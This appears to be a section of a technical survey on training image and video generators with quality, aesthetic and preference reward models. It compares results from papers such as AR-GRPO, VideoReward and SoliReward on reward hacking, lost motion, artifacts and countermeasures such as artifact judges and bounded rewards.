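Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AR-GRPO*, brought a model of technical quality into the reward. They used GRPO, with eight pictures per group, to train LlamaGen, an autoregressive generator. One version of LlamaGen takes an object category from ImageNet, such as "sea anemone", and another takes a text prompt. The reward is a sum of three parts, which the team scaled to similar ranges:

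$$r = \underbrace{\text{CLIP} + \text{HPSv2}}_{\text{match with the request}} + \underbrace{\text{MANIQA}}_{\text{image quality}} + \underbrace{\text{Qwen2.5-VL}}_{\text{realism}}$$

The last part comes from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which is prompted to judge whether the picture looks real, shows the right object, and contains anything strange.

Yuan and colleagues added this judge because they considered MANIQA insufficient. They argued that models like CLIP mainly measure whether the requested content is present, while MANIQA focuses on detail, so both can miss artifacts. For example, an image of a dog with crisp fur but only one eye could score well on both. The later paired test by Hong and colleagues, in which MANIQA did worse than guessing, supports this concern. MANIQA's small crop is unlikely to be the main reason it would miss artifacts in these experiments,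 because most of LlamaGen's images are 256 × 256 pixels and a single 224 × 224 crop covers about three-quarters of that area.

The table shows results for the 343-million-parameter version of LlamaGen, generating images of ImageNet categories at 384 × 384 pixels. The Inception Score is high when an image classifier confidently recognizes the object in each picture and the set covers many categories. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real pictures that the generator can match.

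| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 256.1 | 264.6 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| FID (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.24 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The individual pictures became easier to recognize, but the set became less varied and less like real photographs. The same happened with all four combinations of model size and resolution. Yuan and colleagues call the FID scores comparable, but an increase from 3.08 to 4.24 is 38%. A generator can produce this pattern by drawing the most typical example of each category, which may or may not be what a user wants.

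Training on a mixed reward doesn't show how much of this is due to MANIQA. Yuan and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the reward removed, but none with MANIQA alone. In the table below, the Inception Score, FID and recall are for the smallest LlamaGen (111 million parameters), generating images from ImageNet categories. The other columns are for the largest (775 million), generating images from text prompts. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether the objects, counts, colours and positions match the prompt.

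| Reward | Inception Score | FID | Recall | GenEval | LAION aesthetic | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 193.6 | 5.46 | 0.46 | 0.306 | 4.70 | 0.546 |
| All three parts | 211.7 | 5.91 | 0.40 | 0.324 | 4.81 | 0.551 |
| Without MANIQA | 205.4 | 5.77 | 0.40 | 0.254 | 4.77 | 0.536 |
| Without the realism judge | 231.0 | 6.55 | 0.37 | 0.260 | 4.81 | 0.555 |
| Without CLIP and HPSv2 | 215.5 | 6.00 | 0.39 | 0.225 | 4.79 | 0.541 |

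Recall falls to 0.40 with or without MANIQA, so the other rewards are enough to cause the loss of variety. With MANIQA, the Inception Score is slightly higher and FID is slightly worse. The generator moved furthest from real photographs when it trained on MANIQA, CLIP and HPSv2 without the realism judge. That fits the team's view that those three were not enough, but it doesn't show that MANIQA in particular was responsible.

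DeQA-Score, also a technical quality model, gave 0.551 with MANIQA in the reward and 0.536 without it. This is weak evidence for including MANIQA, because the difference is small and DeQA-Score is poor at detecting artifacts.

The individual GenEval scores are hard to believe. With any one part of the reward removed, training made prompt following worse, even when that part was MANIQA, which doesn't take the prompt as input. Yet on another set of prompts, all the trained versions had better CLIP scores than the original LlamaGen. The paper gives one figure per reward and doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so some of these differences could be chance.

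The runs also show reward hacking late in training. The total reward kept rising while the generator's performance got worse, so Yuan and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 100 for ImageNet categories and step 300 for text prompts. MANIQA, HPSv2 and the judge's answer on whether anything looked strange clearly rose, while CLIP and the judge's other two answers stayed about level. Either MANIQA or the question about strangeness, which was written to catch artifacts, could have been responsible.

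These runs included a KL penalty. Without it, the smallest model's recall fell to 0.32 and its FID rose to 7.83, so the penalty preserved only some of the variety. The evaluation used automatic measures and example pictures but no study of viewers.

### Janus-Pro trained on a preference model

Hong and colleagues used two quality models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and DeQA-Score, only as held-out metrics to evaluate a generator during training. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, for about 3,000 steps in four runs. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the prompt-matching model ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO.

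Training on Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the reward, while the aesthetic and DeQA scores clearly fell. The generator learned to make simple scenes with an easily recognized object in the middle. Training on HPS raised both the reward and the aesthetic score, and gave the pictures vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, over-saturated colours. However, the pictures scored lower on whether they showed the right objects in the right arrangement. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run, because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS moderated these changes but did not remove the over-saturation.

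Structural artifacts appeared with all four rewards. Examples include bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

HPS is a preference model, so its collapse is weak evidence of how long a generator could train on MUSIQ or DeQA-Score before something similar happened. The result for the aesthetic predictor is more informative, because Hong and colleagues measured that model directly. Its score rose while the colours became unrealistic, so it did not detect the over-saturation and, as a reward, would probably not have discouraged it.

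That conclusion does not necessarily apply to models of technical quality. HPS and the aesthetic predictor both use CLIP features, so their agreement is less surprising. DeQA-Score was trained partly on KonIQ-10k, whose raters were told to watch for over-saturation. Its scores in the HPS run would be a useful test, but Hong and colleagues discuss DeQA-Score only for the runs on Grounding DINO and ORM.

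The artifacts appeared with rewards as different as a preference model and an object detector, presumably because none of those rewards penalized them. Replacing HPS with MANIQA or the aesthetic predictor probably wouldn't help, since both did badly in the paired test.

Hong and colleagues conclude that each reward improves its own measure and harms other aspects of the pictures, but their benchmark results are more favourable. GPT-4o scored the realism and aesthetics of pictures generated from WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world (one asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival). The table gives both scores for Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

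| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

Every reward raised the small generator's aesthetics and realism scores, but HPS raised the large generator's aesthetics score and lowered its realism score. This resembles the result in photo restoration, where the worst starting pictures gained the most from a quality reward. However, two model sizes scored by an automatic judge are weak evidence for a general pattern.

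The table also conflicts with the held-out metrics. After the small generator was trained on Grounding DINO or ORM, the LAION predictor rated its pictures as less attractive than before, while GPT-4o rated them as more attractive. The prompts were different, so the two ratings may not be strictly comparable, but developers who relied on only one of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same reward, depending on which they used.

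### An image-only reward that viewers liked

The most favourable result comes from a reward that scores the image without its prompt. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that preference models built on CLIP or BLIP, a similar network, give detailed pictures too low a score. Their reasoning treats the score as roughly

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)\big)}}$$

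where $I(t)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(v;t)$ is the information that the picture shares with it, and $I(v \mid t)$ is everything else in the picture. Suppose the prompt contains 10 units. A plain picture that shares 8 of them and adds 8 of its own scores 0.63. A richer picture that shares 9 and adds 27 scores only 0.47, although it matches the prompt better. The formula is a heuristic, and training on PickScore increased detail in their own experiments, so the bias is probably not as uniform as the argument suggests.

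Their image-only reward, called HP, is a CLIP image network that they trained on 360,000 sets of three ranked pictures. The lower two in each set come from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, where a person preferred the middle picture to the lowest-ranked one. To get the top-ranked picture, the team had a language model add style and detail to the prompt, then gave the result to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They assumed, without a human comparison, that this picture was better than the other two.

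The table shows how often several scorers agreed with these rankings.

| Scorer | Human winner above human loser | Enriched picture above human winner |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |

The LAION predictor did barely better than chance at predicting people's choices. Some of those choices depended on the prompt, which the predictor doesn't receive, but HP doesn't receive it either and reached 65%. PickScore has an advantage in this column because it was trained on the same dataset. HP's 100% in the last column may overstate how well it judges quality in general. All the top-ranked pictures come from one modern generator, so HP could get every pair right just by recognizing that generator's style.

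Ba and colleagues nevertheless got good pictures by training on HP. They used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a fast generator, for 3,000 steps, sending the gradient through the last 3 of 8 denoising steps. Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts, considering both visual appeal and how well the picture expressed the prompt. They preferred the HP-trained generator to the original in 70.9% of comparisons, and to one trained on PickScore in 61.7%.

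This is direct evidence that training on an image-only score can produce pictures that people prefer. CLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor also all gave the HP-trained generator higher scores than the original. But the LAION predictor scored the PickScore-trained generator highest, at 6.92 against 6.67 for the HP-trained one, while viewers preferred the HP-trained one. Ba and colleagues describe distorted styles and colours in the PickScore version, so the predictor again rewarded a change of colour that people seem to have disliked.

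HP learned entirely from generated pictures, ranked in a way that favoured richness and detail, whereas ordinary quality models such as DeQA-Score and MUSIQ learned from individual ratings, mostly of photographs. The team also presents larger JPEG files as evidence of success, since they averaged 7% above the original generator's. A moderate increase can mean richer scenes, but Black and colleagues turned a generator's output into noise by rewarding JPEG file size. The viewers' preference is much better evidence, but it applies to 3,000 steps of training and doesn't show what would happen after 10,000.

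None of the experiments by Yuan, Hong and Ba and their colleagues included a comparison by viewers of a text-to-image generator's output before and after training on MUSIQ, MANIQA or DeQA-Score alone.

### Asking for a score instead of maximizing it

A generator can also learn from a quality model without trying to maximize its score. Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2025), in *IQA-Adapter*, gave the generator SDXL an extra input that specifies how high the quality score of the picture should be. The training works as follows:

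1. Take an existing picture with a caption and compute its score $q$ with a quality model.
2. Add noise to the picture.
3. Have the generator predict the noise, given the caption and $q$.

The loss is the ordinary one for a diffusion model, with $q$ as an additional condition:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, q) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ the noisy picture and $c$ the caption. Training updates only a small adapter and leaves SDXL's weights fixed. It used about 3 million captioned pictures, followed by 170,000 with high aesthetic scores. To get a good picture, the user asks for a score at the 99th percentile of the training set. Asking for a low score produces blur or compression damage, so the adapter learns what lowers the quality score as well as what raises it.

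Unlike reward training, this procedure never favours a picture merely because its score is high. The adapter learns to imitate both a picture with a score of 0.9 and one with a score of 0.3, each under its own label. If the adapter learned perfectly, a request for the 99th percentile would return the kind of picture that gets that score in the training set, and training would not push the generator beyond such pictures. The method also needs no gradient from the quality model, so the scores could come from people.

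Abud and colleagues compared the adapter with gradient guidance, which uses the quality model's gradient to adjust each picture while SDXL is generating it. They experimented with 21 quality and aesthetic models. They report that guidance raised the score from the model it used but generalized poorly to other quality models, and that it can produce highly rated pictures with visible distortions, much like an adversarial attack. When given a high target score, the adapter improved several automatic measures by up to 10% while preserving variety and content, and a viewer study supported the improvement.

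Conditioning protects against pictures that arise only from optimizing for the score, but it does not correct a bias that the quality model already shows on ordinary pictures. If 1% of the training pictures were over-sharpened and the quality model always gave them its highest scores, they would fill the top percentile, and a user who asked for the best possible score would get over-sharpened pictures. Abud and colleagues offer an option that also steers the generator away from low-quality pictures, but they warn that setting it too high over-stylizes the result.

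## Training video generators on quality scores

A video generator has to produce convincing motion as well as good individual frames, but quality scores measure motion poorly. In their survey of video post-training, Li and colleagues note that reliable human judgments of how a video changes over time are scarce and expensive, so developers rely on automatic measures that may be biased. They also warn that stability and expressiveness can conflict. A dog that barely moves is much easier to keep consistent than one that runs.

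### Why a nearly still clip can score well

The fastest way to score a video is to run an image quality model on some of its frames and average the results. *How Accurate are Video Quality Models for Diffusion-Based Video Super-Resolution?* (2026) does this at two frames per second to save computing time, so it scores one in twelve frames of a 24-frame-per-second video. The average ignores frame order, so shuffling the sampled frames would not change it.

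Suppose a user asks for a dog running along a beach, and the generator makes three clips. In the first, the dog stands almost still. In the second, it runs with some natural motion blur. In the third, the camera shakes wildly and the dog smears across the picture. The table below shows invented scores that an image quality model might give five frames of each clip. The motion column shows the amount of movement, from 0 to 1.

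| Clip | Frame scores | Mean | Motion | Mean + 20 × motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly still | 81, 80, 80, 80, 79 | 80 | 0.05 | 81 |
| Running | 76, 70, 68, 72, 74 | 72 | 0.60 | 84 |
| Shaking | 70, 64, 66, 62, 68 | 66 | 1.00 | 86 |

The nearly still clip wins by 8 points on the mean alone. Adding a motion term with a weight of 20 puts the running dog ahead of the nearly still clip, but the shaking clip then beats both. Only a weight between about 14.5 and 15 ranks the running dog first. Capping the motion credit at 0.60 would help, because it would lower the shaking clip's score to 78. But the right amount of motion depends on the prompt, and a clip of a sleeping dog should have very little.

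VBench, a widely used set of automatic tests for video generators, measures frames and motion separately. According to *Preserve, Reveal, Expand* (2026), VBench's imaging quality score averages a model such as MUSIQ over the frames, and its aesthetic quality score does the same with a model such as the LAION predictor. Its dynamic degree measure uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. According to *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025), the code checks whether the fastest-moving 5% of the picture exceeds a speed threshold in each pair of neighbouring frames, and counts the clip as dynamic if enough pairs pass. This detects a frozen clip but not bad motion, and a clip could pass because the camera shakes rather than because its subject moves.

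VBench also measures subject consistency, background consistency and motion smoothness. A frozen clip scores very well on all three, so adding them to a frame-quality reward could push the generator even further toward still clips.

### An aesthetic model as the reward

*VGA-BenchV2* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a quality model used as a video reward. Its model, VAQA-Net, predicts how people rate a video's aesthetics, without using the prompt. The team tuned a network already trained on a video aesthetics database, using 8,366 generated videos that people had rated from 0 to 10. On 1,186 other generated videos, VAQA-Net's overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.876 with human ratings.

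Jiang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the video generator Wan2.1 on this score. The reward for a video $v$ made for a prompt $p$ is

$$\tilde{r}(v, p) = \text{VAQA}(v) - \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid p)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. As written, the formula gives all videos for one prompt the same penalty, so GRPO would cancel it when subtracting the group's average. The penalty can favour one video over another only if the code estimates it separately for each video, as implementations often do.

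On held-out test data, the average aesthetic score rose from 0.49 to 0.52. This appears to be VAQA-Net's own score, so the increase shows that training raised the reward but not that the videos improved. The paper presents examples with more appealing composition, but reports no viewer comparison, motion measurement or score from another model for the trained generator.

The gain is small but not trivial on VAQA-Net's scale. Average scores across 12 generators ranged from 0.20 to 0.50, the score of OpenAI's Sora 2, so the trained Wan2.1 would rank first. However, Wan2.1 scored 0.49 even before this training, higher than the newer Wan2.2 at 0.46, which suggests the two tests used different prompts or settings.

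A loss of motion could easily have gone unnoticed, because none of VAQA-Net's nine specific ratings measures movement. They cover composition, shot size, lighting, tone, colour, depth of field, expression, costume and makeup. The same project also includes VGQA-Net, a model that answers questions about whether actions and trajectories look realistic. Running it on videos from before and after training would have been a simple way to check for lost motion.

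### A video model in place of image models

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OnlineVPO*, tested whether image scorers can choose between videos. They used various generators to make eight videos for each of about 100 prompts, then asked trained annotators to pick the best one for each prompt. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the annotators' choice first. It also gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a score that is 1 when the scorer ranks that choice first, 1/2 when it ranks it second, and so on.

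| Scorer | Chosen video ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (calculated) | 12.5% | 34.0 |
| Aesthetic score | 12.5% | 42.7 |
| ImageReward | 14.3% | 44.2 |
| MPS | 15.1% | 45.5 |
| HPSv2 | 24.6% | 46.3 |
| VideoScore | 41.4% | 67.2 |

The aesthetic score found people's favourite no more often than chance. It wasn't useless, since it placed the favourite in the top half 77% of the time, but it could not pick the best of several decent videos. ImageReward, MPS and HPSv2 are preference models for images and did only somewhat better. (The published figures don't quite fit together. The aesthetic model's other results allow a mean reciprocal rank of at most 41, so there may have been ties or an error.)

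VideoScore did much better. It was trained on people's ratings of generated videos, so it is closer to a quality model than a preference model, although it also rates how well a video matches its prompt. Zhang and colleagues used it to train the generator Open-Sora 1.2 by DPO. At each step, the generator makes several videos for a prompt, and the ones VideoScore rates highest and lowest become the winner and loser. Zhang and colleagues call the method effective and evaluated it with seven of VBench's automatic measures.

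OnlineVPO also loosens the restraint on the generator. Every 200 steps, it replaces DPO's frozen copy of the generator with the current version, because progress slows when the copy stays fixed. If each round reached the optimum of a KL-penalized objective, $n$ rounds would have the same effect as dividing the penalty strength $\beta$ by $n$. In the earlier example of an over-sharpened style, one round at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the style's share from 1% to 3%, and ten rounds would raise it to 99.6%.

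VideoScore's advantage may also have been temporary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, found that it agreed with people's choices 71.7% of the time on short clips from older generators, but only 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing, on videos from newer ones. A reward model trained on the faults of older generators can evidently become useless when newer generators no longer have those faults.

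### Measured losses of motion

The clearest measurement of the still-clip problem comes from *Reward-Forcing*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Wan2.1 to generate video in chunks, each building on the earlier ones. They first trained it on 1,400 examples of the original model's denoising, which gave it consistent motion but little texture. They then trained it by reward backpropagation with ImageReward, an image preference model, scoring only the last frame of each video.

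This raised VBench's combined quality score from 73.3 to 85.9, slightly above the original Wan2.1 at 85.3. When the team scored randomly chosen frames instead, measured motion was more than 10 points lower, plausibly because scoring every part of a video pushes all frames towards the same ideal picture, while scoring only the last frame leaves the others free to differ. A quality model applied to separate frames would create the same incentive, but this experiment did not include one.

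Motion can also decline without any quality reward. *Reward Forcing* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with nearly the same name, reports that distillation made videos increasingly static. Distillation trains a fast generator to imitate a slow one. Showing that a reward reduced motion therefore requires a comparison run without that reward.

Lu and colleagues used a reward to restore the motion. Their method multiplies each video's influence on training by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the motion score from VideoReward, a preference model for video. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reward stronger. A video that scores one point higher than another on motion counts 2.7 times as much at $\beta = 1$ and 148 times as much at $\beta = 1/5$. The table shows VBench results for 128 prompts.

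| Reward strength | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motion reward | 43.8 | 71.4 | 98.9 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 54.7 | 71.7 | 98.3 |
| $\beta = 1/2$ (chosen) | 64.1 | 70.6 | 98.8 |
| $\beta = 1/3$ | 58.6 | 69.3 | 98.4 |
| $\beta = 1/5$ | 94.5 | 68.3 | 96.4 |

With 128 videos, a dynamic degree of 43.8 means that 56 counted as dynamic, and 64.1 means 82. The motion reward clearly helped at moderate strength. At $\beta = 1/5$, 121 videos counted as dynamic, but imaging quality, smoothness and background consistency were at their lowest. This is the same trade-off as in the invented example, where too large a motion bonus favours the shaking clip.

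*CoRe* (2026) reports some runs in which subject consistency, background consistency and motion smoothness all rose because the videos stopped moving. A developer watching only those three measures would have concluded that training was working. But learned rewards don't always reduce motion. In the paper's run with a fixed reward model, dynamic degree stayed the same while imaging quality fell eight points from 67.9 out of 100.

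*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports that the developers of the generator LongCat-Video also got static videos from reward training, and added further rewards to counteract it. The paper proposes a reward model that receives the differences between successive frames as well as the frames themselves. The model is trained to give low scores to videos with suppressed motion and to videos with fabricated motion. Without the fabricated examples, it might learn to penalize only stillness and reward any movement.

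### VideoReward and two versions of DPO

VideoReward gives a video separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained it on 182,000 comparisons between generated videos, in which people compared each pair separately on all three. It is therefore a preference model, but its visual and motion scores, like those of a quality model, do not depend on the prompt. The network computes both from the video before it processes the text.

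Liu and colleagues used the average of the three scores to choose winners and losers for DPO, and trained an internal video generator in two ways. Adapting DPO directly to flow-matching models gives a penalty that depends on the noise level $t$:

$$\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$$

The video is pure noise at $t = 1$ and finished at $t = 0$. At $t = 0.9$, the penalty is at only 1% of its full strength, so the generator can change most freely in the early steps, which usually determine the layout and broad movement. The other version keeps $\beta$ constant. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which VideoReward scored the trained generator's video above the original's, on three sets of prompts.

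| Penalty | Prompts | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker at high noise | VBench | 87.8 | 82.4 | 51.0 |
| Weaker at high noise | VideoGen-Eval | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 |
| Weaker at high noise | TA-Hard | 84.3 | 83.1 | 38.0 |
| Constant | VBench | 93.4 | 69.1 | 75.4 |
| Constant | VideoGen-Eval | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 |
| Constant | TA-Hard | 77.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

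The version with the weaker penalty easily beat the original generator on visual and motion quality, but Liu and colleagues describe it as reward hacking, with visible artifacts. Its VBench quality score fell from 84.4 to 81.5, compared with 84.2 for the constant version. The visual score would not have revealed the problem. The motion score was higher for the hacked version on all three sets of prompts, and only the match with the prompt was clearly worse.

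A generator can raise its visual and motion quality scores, which don't depend on the prompt, by making attractive, smoothly moving videos of something else. Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The team used a reward model's gradient to guide generation, without retraining the generator, and gave equal weight to visual and motion quality and none to the prompt. The resulting videos won 86% of comparisons on visual quality and 93% on motion quality, but only 27% on matching the prompt.

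VideoReward supplied both the training labels and the win rates, so the table alone doesn't show that the constant version made better videos. Liu and colleagues also had people compare that version with the original generator on the VideoGen-Eval prompts, and report that the human judgments agreed with the automatic results. They warn that too much DPO training still badly damaged the videos, which they limited by training only small add-on weights.

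They also acknowledge that VideoReward can keep giving high scores even when people see a marked drop in quality, and attribute this to the reward being differentiable. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hacked version was trained with DPO and never received VideoReward's gradient.

*RewardVerse* (2026) reports that training Wan2.2 with GRPO on VideoReward's visual quality score alone raised imaging quality from 0.640 to 0.648. But VBench's measure of whether people perform the requested action fell from 0.90 to 0.80, and its combined score for following the text fell from 0.428 to 0.392. Motion smoothness and subject consistency also fell slightly. One would expect this from a reward that ignores the prompt, but the differences are small, and the paper promotes a rival reward model. The action scores are all multiples of 0.05, so they may come from very few clips.

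### A reward model with fewer extreme scores

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to make the reward model itself harder to exploit. Annotators judged single videos as pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match with the prompt. Five annotators agreed more on these judgments than on which of two videos was better (chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 compared with 0.35). The resulting model learns from judgments of single videos, as quality models do, but it penalizes broken anatomy and impossible physics rather than blur or dull colour.

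The usual loss for training on pairs rewards the model for scoring a pass above a fail. It places no limit on how much the scores of two passing videos can differ, so the model may give a few of them extremely high scores because of some irrelevant cue. A generator would then learn to imitate those few. Lian and colleagues add pairs of passing videos and treat each pair as a tie:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

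Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Shrinking all the score differences by the same factor would not change the advantages in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. The tie loss can help by moving outliers closer to the other scores. In a group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the top video has an advantage of 1.70. If its score drops to 4, its advantage falls to 1.34.

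The team trained the generator HunyuanVideo with several versions of the reward model. One version adds a loss that trains the reward model to classify each video as pass or fail. The results include VideoReward's motion score and a VBench-2.0 measure of how realistic generated people look.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pass/fail pairs | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | not applicable | 0.843 | −0.098 |
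| Without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| With ties | 78.3–78.5% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| With ties and classification loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

Three reward models with almost the same accuracy produced quite different generators. This is good evidence that test-set accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a reward, although each result seems to come from a single run. The evidence that the tie loss prevents reward hacking is weaker, because both outcome metrics are automatic and neither measures how much the people or objects move.

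Lian and colleagues also trained HunyuanVideo directly on VideoReward's motion score, and example videos still contained deformed bodies and impossible physics. But that score reached only 0.161, about half the score they got by training on their own reward. The run had barely optimized its reward, so it is weak evidence of how exploitable VideoReward is.

### Missing tests of video quality models

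None of these experiments trained a generator on DOVER, FAST-VQA or VBench's frame-averaged MUSIQ and LAION scores. Researchers use those models mainly to judge finished videos. In video restoration, *FastVR* (2026) compares methods using DOVER, image quality models and full-reference metrics. On SPMCS, a set of artificially degraded videos, its own method has the highest DOVER score (11.7) and a PSNR of 23.5, while SeedVR2 has the best PSNR (26.1) but a DOVER score of 8.6. DOVER may be correctly favoring clearer detail, or it may be favoring invented detail, as image quality models do in some super-resolution experiments.

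Using a reward model to choose among finished videos is a gentler test of it than training a generator on its scores. In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a reward model with separate scores for following the prompt, physical coherence and perceptual quality, which covers blur, flicker, compression damage and similar faults. They made eight videos per prompt with each of three generators and kept the one their model rated highest. The kept videos scored 0.27 to 1.01 points higher overall on VBench than those chosen by the strongest rival. But the selection used all three scores together, so the result doesn't show how well the perceptual quality score works alone.

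Of these video experiments, the VAQA-Net run is most similar to the experiments that trained image generators on the LAION predictor alone. *SHIFT* (2026) describes reward hacking as especially severe in video, because videos contain so much data and the supervision is sparse. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training comparable image and video generators on the same frame score.

The compute required probably explains part of the gap. At the speed Wang and colleagues measured for the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, 1,000 training steps take about 2,500 GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as for FLUX.1-dev. A smaller generator would make the experiment practical, since the main training run by Lu and colleagues took under 200 GPU-hours. One could train the small Wan2.1 on the average MUSIQ score of its frames and train a control without that reward. One could then have viewers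 compare the clips and measure how much each generator's subjects still move.

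## Countermeasures compared

Developers have tried to prevent reward hacking by changing the reward, how training uses it, or the limits on how much training can change the generator. Researchers have tested a few of the remedies described earlier directly on quality models, with mixed results. Switching off parts of the LAION predictor did not stop a generator from collapsing, but a defect map turned CLIP-IQA's image network into a useful reward for super-resolution.

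The methods below are for text-prompted generators. Their experiments used preference models, measures of prompt matching or text accuracy, or purpose-built classifiers as rewards. None of the experiments repaired an existing quality model such as MUSIQ or DeQA-Score, so any claim about how these remedies would work with a quality score is partly inference.

### A judge that looks only for faults

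Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts with every reward they tried, and their remedy is another reward, ArtifactReward, which penalizes only those. It asks the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{no}} + p_{\text{yes}}}$$

The team left the model's weights alone and tuned only the question, using about 200 labelled images:

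1. Ask the current question about each image and collect the wrong answers.
2. Have a language model explain the errors and rewrite the question.
3. Keep the versions that give the correct labels the highest probability, and repeat.

The paper's example of a tuned question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic style.

The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of pictures generated for the WISE prompts. Each cell gives the score without ArtifactReward, then with it. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines four rewards, including HPS.

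| Other reward | Realism, Janus-Pro 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
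| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons. Aesthetic scores fell in all six runs that included HPS, but stayed above the untrained generator's. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If so, the drop is partly a sign of success.

On EvalAlign, another benchmark with an automatic judge, HPS alone lowered the small generator's score for faithful depiction from 0.764 to 0.757. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.930. These results are more useful than ArtifactReward's 80% accuracy on the paired images, which may include some of the images used for tuning.

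However, people did not compare the trained generators' pictures. ArtifactReward and the benchmark judges are all multimodal language models, which may miss the same faults. If a generator learned to draw a bent tennis racket in a way that Qwen2.5-VL doesn't detect, GPT-4o might not detect it either.

ArtifactReward seems well suited to combining with a quality model, since MANIQA and the LAION predictor often scored the flawed image higher. The result would depend heavily on the scale of each score. In the four example pairs that Hong and colleagues print, ArtifactReward's scores for the two images differ by 0.35 to 0.57, while HPS's differ by at most 0.06. If a developer added the ArtifactReward and HPS scores, ArtifactReward would determine the ranking in all four pairs. It would have almost no influence if added to MUSIQ, whose scale runs to about 100, because a difference of one MUSIQ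 point would outweigh the largest possible difference in ArtifactReward.

Combining ordinary rewards has the same difficulty. *The Image as Its Own Reward* trained Stable Diffusion 3 on a mixture of PickScore and text accuracy (how well software can read the words in a picture). Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but PickScore fell from 21.70 to 21.60. The text reward apparently dominated training, and a different weighting might have reversed the result.

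### Rewards with a ceiling

A raw quality score gives no indication of when a picture is good enough. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, take that information from real pictures. They replace the raw score $R$ with

$$B(R) = -\eta \log\left(1 + e^{(T-R)/\eta}\right)$$

The target $T$ is the 75th percentile of the scores for real pictures with the desired attribute, and $\eta$ is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The capped reward cannot exceed zero. Its slope is close to 1 for scores far below the target, 1/2 at the target, and close to 0 far above it.

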